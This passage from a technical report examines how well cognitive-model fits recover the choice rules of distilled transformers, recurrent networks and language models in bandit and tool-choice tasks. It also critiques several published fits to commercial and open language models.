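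The researchers compared each network with four candidate models, all of which update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but choose tools differently. The full planner is the one from the distillation experiment. The one-step rule scores a tool by how confident the player would be in the best answer after one more result. The entropy rule picks the tool that most reduces uncertainty about the target for its cost. The fixed-plan rule chooses the whole sequence of tools before any results come in. The planner and the one-step rule differ mainly when a tool's result helps in deciding which tool to use next.

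Wu and colleagues generated 200,000 tasks and had the candidates and a random player produce histories. They kept the histories on which at least one pair of candidates differed by 0.10 or more, then selected 4,096 that covered different kinds of disagreement. They fixed this set before looking at any trained network. The threshold applies to the most different pair on each history, but the identification condition concerns the pair that differs least on average. The researchers acknowledge that their selection doesn't guarantee that this condition is met.

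They later added a fifth candidate, which looks at most two tool calls ahead. The table gives each network's average distance from all five.

| Training | Full planner | Two steps | One step | Entropy | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final outcome | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.249 | 0.286 |
| Reward for immediate progress | 0.219 | 0.174 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Outcome reward plus adjusted progress reward | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.289 |
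| Distillation from the planner | 0.018 | 0.075 | 0.214 | 0.267 | 0.301 |

Networks rewarded for the final outcome were closest to the planner, and networks rewarded for immediate progress were closest to the one-step rule. On a separate set of 1,024 histories where the planner and the one-step rule favor different actions, the first group agreed with the planner 88.7% of the time and the second agreed with the one-step rule 86.5% of the time. The third row shows that rewarding intermediate steps doesn't by itself make a network shortsighted. In that condition, the researchers designed the extra rewards to cancel out over a whole episode and leave the best actions unchanged.

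The distilled network is 0.018 from the planner and 0.075 from the two-step rule, so those two candidates are between 0.057 and 0.093 apart. For the outcome-trained network, which is 0.043 from the planner, the identification condition requires them to be more than 0.086 apart. The published figures are not enough to tell whether this condition holds. The planner is still the nearest candidate on these histories, but only by a small margin.

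Probing the networks' internal activity would not have distinguished the two kinds of training. A linear decoder recovered the probabilities of the four targets about equally well from networks trained either way, with errors of 0.021 and 0.024. The networks had similar information about the target but used it differently, so decoding that information didn't reveal the choice rule.

### From one step to planning

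In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied how much credit a tool call received for later progress. With a credit discount γ of 0, a call gets credit only for the progress it makes immediately. With γ = 1, it also gets full credit for all later progress, which on average favors the same actions as rewarding the final outcome. They trained five networks at each of ten values of γ. The last two columns of the table compare the nearest candidate with and without the two-step rule.

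| γ | Distance to planner | To two-step | To one-step | Nearest without two-step | Nearest with two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.218 | 0.172 | 0.038 | one-step | one-step |
| 0.50 | 0.179 | 0.129 | 0.073 | one-step | one-step |
| 0.70 | 0.128 | 0.077 | 0.118 | one-step | two-step |
| 0.85 | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.157 | planner | two-step |
| 0.90 | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.168 | planner | unclear |
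| 1 | 0.049 | 0.086 | 0.178 | planner | planner |

As γ rises, the networks move from one-step choice to planning. Without the two-step rule among the candidates, a researcher would have reported a switch somewhere between γ = 0.70 and γ = 0.85, and given the networks at both values labels that fit worse than the two-step rule. At γ = 0.90, three of the five networks were closest to the planner and two to the two-step rule, so a researcher who trained only one network could have reported either.

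Even "two-step" is a doubtful description of the middle networks. Their training didn't require them to look exactly two calls ahead; it only gave less weight to later progress. The set lacks the natural candidate, a planner that maximizes the discounted reward. The choice of measure also matters. At γ = 0.70, the one-step rule had a slightly smaller average distance from the networks than the planner in the set did, but on the 1,024 histories where the two disagree, the networks' top choices matched the planner more often (49.0% vs. 42.4%).

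The researchers repeated the main comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model. They described the task in ordinary sentences, with invented words for the targets, tools and results, and fine-tuned the model to reply with a one-letter code for its action. After training on final outcomes, the model was 0.131 from the planner and 0.191 from the one-step rule. After training on immediate progress, it was 0.268 from the planner and 0.114 from the one-step rule. The order of these distances stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the descriptions with wording the model had not seen in training.

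These distances are too large for the identification condition. A third version of the model, which learned to copy the planner, was 0.082 from the planner and 0.127 from the one-step rule, so the two rules are at most 0.209 apart on these histories. To meet the condition, they would have to be more than 0.228 apart for the model trained on progress and more than 0.262 apart for the one trained on outcomes. The result is good evidence that different rewards shift a language model's choices in different directions, but weaker evidence that either model follows the rule nearest to it, because an algorithm missing from the set could be much closer.

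The size of the smallest distance matters because some candidate will always be nearest, even if none fits well. In a control experiment, Wu and colleagues shuffled the tool descriptions so that they no longer matched the tools. Every version of the model was then between 0.67 and 0.72 from every candidate, and the planner was nearest even for the model trained on immediate progress, at 0.671. A researcher therefore needs a distance limit beyond which every candidate is rejected. Wu and colleagues claim only to find the closest policy in the candidate set, not the algorithm inside the network.

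### What happens when the rewards change

Models that agree on everything a player has done may still disagree about what the player would do if somebody intervened. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives an example in which two internal models of the world account equally well for everything an observer has seen of an AI system. When somebody sets one of the variables from outside, the two models favor opposite decisions.

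Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, measured how often good predictors fail in this way by fitting neural networks to choices generated by known cognitive models. In one task, simulated players chose 200 times among four options whose payoffs drifted. Each player combined Rescorla-Wagner learning with a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, and Xie varied the weight on each part. At a reward weight of 1, players used only the learned values, apart from a 10% chance of choosing at random.

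Xie trained three kinds of network on the choices of 1,000 players and tested them on 250 new players. The networks were a small transformer, a fine-tuned version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, and a GRU, which is a recurrent network that carries a summary from trial to trial. None of the networks received the players' parameters.

The intervention swapped rewards between players. For example, to predict one player's choice on trial 160, a network received that player's real choices on the first 159 trials, but the rewards another player had received on those trials. Xie also ran the true generating model on the same altered records. The table gives the results at a reward weight of 1. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the player's real choice.

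| Model | Loss with real rewards | Increase after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| True generating model | 0.356 | 2.067 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.458 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.392 | 0.194 |

With the real rewards, the true model typically gave the real choice a probability of 0.70, and Llama gave it 0.68. After the swap, these probabilities fell to 0.09 and 0.56. The true model's fell so far because it gives 92.5% of its probability to the option with the highest value. The loss values imply that the swapped rewards made a different option look best on about 65% of trials.

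The networks could mostly do without the rewards because past choices carry much of the same information. A player who keeps choosing option 3 has probably done well with it. When Xie trained Llama on choices alone, its loss was 0.475, compared with 0.392 with rewards and 1.386 for guessing. Somebody who altered the rewards in a fitted network's input and saw its predictions hardly change might wrongly conclude that these players cared little about reward.

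Xie also compared the changes in choice probability directly. For each choice, the response error is half the summed absolute difference between the fitted model's changes and the true model's. With two options, if the true model's probability for A falls by 0.9 and the fitted model's falls by 0.3, the error is 0.6. A plain Rescorla-Wagner model with a softmax predicted worse than all three networks, with a loss of 0.556, but had the lowest response error, at 0.407, compared with 0.501 to 0.592 for the networks.

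The Rescorla-Wagner model had an advantage here because the players used the same learning rule. In Xie's second task, the players explored a five-by-five grid in which nearby squares gave similar rewards, and could generalize from one square to its neighbors. The Rescorla-Wagner model can't generalize this way. Llama beat it at both prediction (1.946 against 2.182) and response (0.368 against 0.487), so a simple formula isn't necessarily more faithful than a network.

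Knowing the right family of models helped more than finding the right parameters. Xie fitted the true generating model to individual players in the first task. Depending on the reward weight, 85% to 97% of players had several parameter settings that fit exactly equally well. Yet at a reward weight of 1, swapping rewards raised the fitted model's loss by 1.873, close to the increase of 2.060 for the true model on the same validation players. A fitted model can therefore respond much as the player would, even when other learning rates are also consistent with the data.

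The increase in loss also depends on how the experimenter changes the rewards. Setting every reward to 50 raised the true model's loss by 1.043, about half as much as swapping rewards did. Deleting the rewards from the transformer's input raised its loss by 0.257 even when the players had ignored rewards, probably because the transformer had never received a record in that form. An experimenter should therefore compare the fitted model with the player under the same change, rather than use the size of the increase in loss to measure how much rewards matter.

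Xie also used networks as the players. In one version, Xie gave a GRU that had learned from reward-driven players a new, random output layer, then fitted fresh models to its choices. The Rescorla-Wagner model now had a larger response error (0.114) than a fitted GRU (0.079). But this player's choices were almost random, and swapping its rewards raised its loss by only 0.043, so the comparison is weak evidence about a transformer with a strong learning rule.

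Researchers can swap the rewards in a distilled transformer's input, which they can't do with a person's memory, and compare how the source algorithm, the transformer and the fitted model respond. If the source and the transformer change in the same way but the fitted model doesn't, the fitted model is wrong about what drives the choices.

### Recurrent networks as a check on the candidate set

A list of formulas can't contain an algorithm that nobody thought of. Some researchers therefore fit a small recurrent network to the choices and work out the learning rule from the network. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, penalized such a network for carrying information from one trial to the next, so that it would keep only the variables it needed. They tested it on 500,000 choices by a simulated Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.3.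 The network kept two of its five variables, and each changed only after the learner chose the corresponding option, as the Q-learner's values do. It also recovered the different variables of an actor-critic learner, which tracks average reward and a preference between the options.

*Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2024) used networks with one to four units. On simulated reinforcement learners and Bayesian learners, these networks predicted about as well as the true model when they had the same number of variables. The networks need more data than a formula does. On animal data, they took 500 to 3,000 trials to overtake the standard cognitive models, although pooling data from several animals cut this to 350 for one mouse.

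The 2025 journal version, *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, applied the same analysis to an artificial agent and found evidence of a wrong attribution. The agent was a recurrent network trained for reward on a two-step task, like the network whose behavior Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues called model-based in 2016. The researchers plotted how much each result changed the agent's preference against the preference it already had. The plot resembled that of a Bayesian learner that tracks which state is currently good, rather than that of a planner, which supports the suspicion raised by Akam and colleagues' simulations. The match wasn't exact, because the same preference could change by slightly different amounts depending on the agent's history.

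Recurrent networks can also help choose the experiments. In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) fitted a varied group of Miller and colleagues' networks to an agent's choices, then searched for a reward schedule that would make the networks behave most differently from one another. They ran the agent on that schedule, added the results to the data and repeated the process. For a Q-learner and an actor-critic learner, this method reached the same accuracy as random schedules with 5 to 10 times fewer experiments.

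The schedules look different from those psychologists usually design. To separate Q-learners with learning rates of 0.2 and 0.05, the search alternated blocks that rewarded one option, both, or the other, and left out a single reward in the middle. That omission appeared in all ten runs because it makes the fast learner's preference drop sharply while the slow learner's hardly moves.

Éltető and colleagues warn that choosing experiments to separate a fixed list of models can backfire if all the models are wrong, because the search then collects data useful only for comparing those models. They cite earlier studies that found cases where random experiments did better. Histories chosen to separate models carry the same risk, so a set should also include some ordinary or random histories.

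### A design for a full test

Together these methods would allow a direct test of cognitive-model fitting, but no published study appears to have applied them all to transformers with known source algorithms. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) did part of this in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*. They fitted 21 cognitive models to recurrent networks trained for reward and to 31 people, all playing the same four-armed bandit for 300 trials. According to the fits, the networks had a stronger habit of repeating choices than the people did, and only the people favored uncertain options. The networks had no known source algorithm, so these descriptions could not be checked against one.

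This report proposes starting with transformers distilled from algorithms that a standard fit is likely to confuse. The table lists four such algorithms, the error to expect from each, and histories that should expose that error.

| Source algorithm | Likely wrong label | Histories that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learner with softmax choice | optimism bias | the same rewards in a different order |
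| Symmetric learner with a repetition habit | optimism bias | all plays paid, or none |
| Thompson sampling | softmax that becomes less noisy | the same averages after few or many plays |
| UCB | very noisy softmax | the same averages with different play counts |

For each source, the experimenter would train at least five networks from different starting weights and measure each network's distance from the source, both on the network's own play and on the histories in the last column. If a network is too far from the source, the experimenter would score the fit only against that network's own probabilities.

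Each network would next play as a simulated participant, making 200 to 300 choices, as people do in many of these experiments. Wu and colleagues trained their UCB network on records of at most 16 plays, so 300 choices would have to come from about 19 separate games or from a network trained on longer games. *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation* used 500 simulated trials per model because more trials did not make identification significantly more accurate. Repeating the fits with many thousands of choices would still be worthwhile, since any error that remains can't come from a shortage of data.

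The source algorithms should play the same games as the networks, with the same number of choices. If the fitting procedure mislabels both a source algorithm and the network trained to run it, the problem is in the candidate set or the procedure itself. If it mislabels only the network, the cause is probably the network's small departures from the source. Ordinary model recovery can detect only the first kind of error.

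The person who fits the models should receive the choices and rewards labelled with random codes, and commit to a candidate set and a decision rule before learning which source is which. Otherwise they could easily add a repetition term after noticing that the habit learner had been classified as an optimist. Some of the fits should also leave the true source out of the candidate set. If a network runs UCB and the candidate set doesn't include UCB, the correct report is that no candidate is adequate. A procedure that never gives this answer will mislabel any learner outside its candidate set.

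Exact choice probabilities make it possible to set a standard for "adequate". On new games played by the network, the experimenter can calculate the average loss of the fitted model and the average loss of the network's own probabilities, which is the lowest any model can achieve in expectation. The gap between them limits the average distance between the two policies on those games:

average distance ≤ √(gap / 2)

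If the network's own loss is 0.50 per choice and the fitted model's is 0.52, the gap is 0.02 and the average distance is at most 0.10. This limit applies only to games like those the network plays, so the experimenter would also score the fitted model on the separating histories and on records with swapped rewards. If a Rescorla-Wagner model came within 0.02 of a Thompson-sampling network in ordinary play but missed by 0.30 when the same averages came from many more plays, it would be a good predictor with the wrong choice rule.

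## Do the results carry over to language models?

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, attribute the rigid choices of three commercial language models to low learning rates and very high inverse temperatures. But a player that ignored rewards and always repeated its first choice would have about the same fitted values. Errors like this come from the formula and the task, so they carry over to language models. Correct results on small distilled transformers are weaker evidence about language models, which may choose in ways that none of those transformers do.

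### A fit that explains stubborn choices

Wang and colleagues (a different group from the earlier Wang groups) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between Planet X and Planet Y. Each choice earned either 100 gold coins or nothing. The prompt listed all earlier choices and results, and the model answered with one letter. In one condition, both planets paid 25% of the time. In the other, X paid 75% of the time and Y 25%. The researchers also varied the decoding settings, which control how a program draws an answer from the model's probabilities. They ran each combination of model, condition and setting 200 times, with 100 trials per run.

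When the planets were equally good, the models usually kept choosing the same one. At a temperature of 0, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of misses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. When X was better, all three chose it at least 95% of the time at that temperature.

The researchers fitted only one model to these choices, Rescorla-Wagner with softmax. They started both values at 0 and capped the inverse temperature at 5. They fitted the model hierarchically, estimating a group average together with each run's parameters.

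| Condition | Average learning rate | Average inverse temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Both planets pay 25% | 0.09 to 0.22 | just under 5 |
| X pays 75%, Y pays 25% | 0.17 to 0.33 | just under 5, except 0.93 for Gemini at the most random setting |

They interpret the results to mean that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so early luck turns into a lasting preference. They attribute the ceiling on the inverse temperature to "genuine over-determinism", but in their closing suggestions they allow that a wrong model could also have caused it. They generated choices from the fitted model to check it, but do not report comparing them with the real choices.

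That comparison would probably have gone badly when both planets rewarded the player 25% of the time. The value of a planet that the player keeps visiting then averages 0.25, and the other planet's value is never below 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, the log-odds of staying average at most 1.25, or a probability of 0.78. The fitted model would therefore switch on at least a fifth of trials. It would need an inverse temperature of about 14 to stay 97% of the time. When X rewards the player 75% of the time, the same calculation gives a 0.98 probability of staying, so the limit matters much less.

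### The same parameters from a player that never learns

Suppose a player chooses X on the first trial and repeats that choice for all 100 trials, whatever happens. The formula still uses the player's rewards. Every win raises the value of X above 0 while the value of Y stays at 0, so a higher inverse temperature always makes the player's choices more probable, and the fitted inverse temperature reaches its limit of 5. If the learning rate is very low, the value of X takes many trials to rise, and if it is high, a few misses bring the value back down. The best-fitting learning rate is about 0.12 when X is rewarded 25% of the time and about 0.2 when it is rewarded 75% of the time. Both fall within the ranges that Wang and colleagues found. The fit also reproduces their higher learning rates in the second condition, although this player learns nothing in either.

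The real models did respond to rewards. They almost always began with X, but at one setting DeepSeek chose the planets equally often overall, though most single runs heavily favored one, so it must often have left X after early misses. This pattern could come from a Rescorla-Wagner learner, a learner with a strong habit, or a player that tries planets until one gives a reward and then stays. The known cases support part of the explanation, that the choices are highly predictable and that an early win can settle the rest of a run. They don't show whether the models learn slowly or whether they stay because of values or habit.

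An experimenter could tell some of these possibilities apart with a record of ten misses on X and no visits to Y. The fitted Rescorla-Wagner model gives each planet a probability of 0.5, because both values are still 0. A player with a habit would stay with X, while a Rescorla-Wagner learner whose values started at 0.5 would prefer Y.

Some of the determinism also comes from the decoding settings. A temperature of 0, which Schubert and colleagues used in their fits to Claude, always selects the most probable answer. Another of the four settings used a top-p of 0.5, which restricts the draw to the smallest set of answers whose probabilities add up to at least one half. When there are only two answers, that leaves only the more probable one. These two settings therefore remove nearly all randomness, whatever probabilities the network gives. The models were also stubborn at the default-like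 setting, which is better evidence that their probabilities are extreme.

Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the decoding changes how the behavior looks but not the underlying strategy. The fit can't support this conclusion because the limit on the inverse temperature hides changes in it. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds between the answers, so it should also halve the inverse temperature. When both planets had a 25% chance of giving a reward, DeepSeek's switching after misses rose from a few percent to about 15% at the most random setting, but its fitted inverse temperature stayed just under 5.

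### An uncertainty bonus with the wrong sign

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, fitted the same formulas to people, language models and standard bandit algorithms, so their results include a check on known cases. One task had two machines with fixed average payoffs and lasted ten rounds. The other had four machines whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. The main formula is a softmax with inverse temperature β over the scores

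Q(k) + φS(k) + ρ × (1 if machine k was the last choice, otherwise 0)

where Q(k) and S(k) are the mean and standard deviation of an ideal observer's beliefs about machine k. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low β as random exploration, φ as directed exploration toward uncertain machines, and ρ as a tendency to repeat choices. For the two-machine task they also fitted the regression that Tomov and colleagues used, in which w₃ measures how strongly total uncertainty flattens the choices.

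They conclude that language models explore more like people in the simple task when they write out their reasoning before answering. In the drifting task, φ was negative for every language model, and they conclude that the models fail to direct their exploration effectively. The journal version keeps both conclusions. The table shows two of the algorithms beside people and two DeepSeek models.

| Player | φ, two machines | w₃, two machines | φ, four machines |
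|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1.40 | 1.06 | −9.98 |
| Thompson sampling | −1.84 | 0.18 | −13.18 |
| People | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | −0.71 | −4.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 3.61 | 1.95 | −2.46 |

In the four-machine task, the fit gives UCB a large penalty for uncertainty instead of a bonus. The ideal observer assumes that payoffs drift, so its standard deviation is about 2 points for a machine in constant use and grows to about 9 for one that hasn't been played for a long time. With φ at −9.98, the formula lowers the neglected machine's score by about 70 points relative to the one in constant use. UCB itself assumes fixed payoffs and adds points for uncertainty, but only a few. After 100 rounds, a machine with three plays and a standard deviation of 2 in its rewards gets a bonus of about 4.5, which is small compared with the differences between machines, whose average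 payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80. UCB therefore rarely returns to a bad machine, and the fit can represent this only as a penalty for uncertainty.

A language model with a negative φ may therefore be treating the payoffs as fixed, so the negative φ doesn't show that the model lacks an uncertainty bonus. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar based on different evidence. Both UCB and the language models committed heavily to certain machines by about round 50 and adjusted only later.

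The fit to the two-machine task gives UCB a bonus of the right sign. But it also gives UCB a w₃ of 1.06, close to the 1 expected from an exact Thompson sampler, although UCB chooses without randomness. The real Thompson sampler gets 0.18, probably largely because it used a different prior from the ideal observer's and had to estimate the reward noise. A high w₃ in a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that the model varies its randomness with its uncertainty.

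### Memory and decisiveness

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, compared 46 people with a wide range of language models on a task that separated gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time, and the other three showed red 50% of the time. The player sampled buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then named the biased one.

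Their model keeps an evidence score h for each button and updates it after every result:

h ← (1 − β)h + new evidence

Here β is a memory parameter, not the inverse temperature. When β is 0, the player keeps all the evidence. When it is above 0, the player forgets, and when it is below 0, early evidence gains weight, which the researchers call stubbornness. The probability of choosing a button is proportional to exp(κh), adjusted for a fixed preference for each letter and for avoiding unavailable buttons. The parameter κ measures how decisively the player follows the evidence, and it has separate values for sampling and for the final answer.

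Guiomar and colleagues simulated players using the fitted parameters, and the simulated players reproduced the main patterns in the behavior of people and language models. They also fitted a reference player whose final answer was always the most probable button. This player should have a β of 0 and an unlimited κ for the final answer, and the fit gave −0.016 and 9.97. The parameters therefore seem to describe a strong player well.

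The fits are much harder to interpret for weak language models. If κ is 0 in both phases, the evidence has no effect on any choice, so β can't be estimated from any record of choices. Seven of the language models had κ values that rounded to 0.000 in both phases, and six of those had a β between 0.97 and 1.00. The choices of these six provide almost no evidence about memory, although the paper interprets large values of β in poor performers as forgetfulness or stubbornness.

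A negative β causes a different problem. With little reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a β of −0.401 and a final κ of 0.026, which the researchers would call nearly random. But with this β, the weight on the first result grows by a factor of 1.4 every round, reaching a multiplier of 112 in a 15-round game. Multiplying that by κ gives 2.9, where 1 would mean choosing in proportion to the evidence, so in long games this fitted player depends heavily on its first result.

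With more reasoning, the same language model had a β of 0.020 and a κ of 1.82. The researchers also compared each final answer with the best answer given the same evidence. Extended reasoning reduced the loss, which also supports the claim that reasoning improves the use of evidence.

### Language models trained on UCB

Some language models have a partly known algorithm because researchers trained them to follow one. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on recorded UCB choices, using the same kind of loss as algorithm distillation. They scored each model or algorithm by the share of its comparisons with the others in which it earned significantly more reward. On ordinary bandits, the fine-tuned model scored 65.6% and UCB scored 90.6%. On a film-recommendation task where rewards depended on the user, the model scored 89.3% and UCB scored 96.4%.

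These scores varied widely with the form of the input, though they don't measure how often the model made UCB's choice. On ordinary bandits, the model scored 65.6% when it trained and played with the raw list of trials, but 28.3% when the prompt gave precomputed summaries. On the film task, it scored 28.6% with the raw list and 89.3% when the prompt included UCB's estimates and bonuses.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested for posterior sampling, did measure how often a model's choices matched its target algorithm's. In *When Greedy Wins*, they trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to imitate UCB on bandits with five machines. They trained some models on worked examples of UCB's arithmetic and rewarded others whenever their choices matched UCB's, leaving them to find their own reasoning. On tasks like those in training,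 both 7-billion-parameter versions matched UCB on more than 80% of the first 50 choices, and the version trained on worked examples matched it more closely.

Because UCB picks a single machine, a match rate of 80% corresponds to an average total variation distance of 0.20. The distance was 0.009 for Wu and colleagues' small network distilled from UCB and 0.082 for their Qwen model trained to copy a planner. Matching 80% of choices is also easier than it sounds, because a player that always chose the machine with the highest average reward would match 83% of the choices in the first 50 rounds of UCB's own records.

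The version trained by reward on normally distributed payoffs settled on a different formula, which it wrote out in 98% of its explanations:

average reward + C √(ln(n + 1)/n)

where n is the number of plays of that machine. UCB has the total number of plays inside the logarithm. With C at 0.5, UCB's bonus for a machine with two plays is 0.76 after 100 rounds and 0.84 after 300. The new formula gives 0.37 however long the machine stands idle, so the model may never return to it. This formula described the model's choices better than UCB did, although the model made arithmetic mistakes and leaned toward the highest average when it departed from the formula. A fit that rejected UCB here would be correct, even though UCB was the teacher.

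But written reasoning can't replace a behavioral test. Chen and colleagues also trained a version on worked examples with rewards of 0 or 1, then tested it on tasks with negative rewards. On one of these tasks, 78% of the time it chose a machine other than the one its own calculation ranked highest.

### How far the known cases transfer

The best argument for transfer is that a fit gives the same parameters to any person, small transformer or language model with the same choices and rewards. The player that always repeats X shows that a low learning rate and an inverse temperature at the limit don't establish slow learning. UCB's negative φ shows that this parameter can have the wrong sign. Neither conclusion requires a further assumption about language models.

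The shared architecture adds a weaker argument, since these language models, like the distilled transformers, could compute each choice from scratch using the record in their input. The prompt can also rule out some algorithms. Chen and colleagues gave their Qwen models only each machine's number of plays and average reward. A Rescorla-Wagner value depends on the order of rewards, so no model could compute it from this summary.

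The frequency of a particular error is much less likely to carry over to language models. A language model has learned expectations from text that a transformer trained only on bandit tasks lacks. Words such as "slot machine" or a familiar film title may suggest how rewarding an option will be before the first trial. If a fit sets the starting values to 0, the effect of these expectations shows up in its other parameters instead.

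Names and positions have a similar effect. In the button task, Llama 3.1 8B had a fitted preference of 0.92 for the letter A during sampling, where 0.25 would be neutral. In Wang and colleagues' unequal condition, the better planet was always X, which the models also tended to choose first, so a preference for X would look like successful learning. Swapping the labels between runs would distinguish label preference from learning.

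Researchers can build some of these complications into a known case by distilling a transformer from a learner that prefers one letter or starts with unusual values. They can also train a transformer on several algorithms at once, which would imitate a language model that mixes strategies. Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed parameters can't capture a change of strategy within a game, and that some sampling choices look as if the strategy did change.

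Written reasoning is harder to imitate with a small transformer, because the language model can produce a new argument on every trial. In sample responses from Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT and DeepSeek choose the machine with the higher average, while Gemini chooses the one with the lower average because it has played that machine less. If one model alternated between these arguments, a fit with constant parameters would describe a blend that the model never used on any trial. Chen and colleagues' Qwen models are a better test case for this problem because they reason in text, so researchers can compare each choice with both UCB and the formula in the model's explanation.
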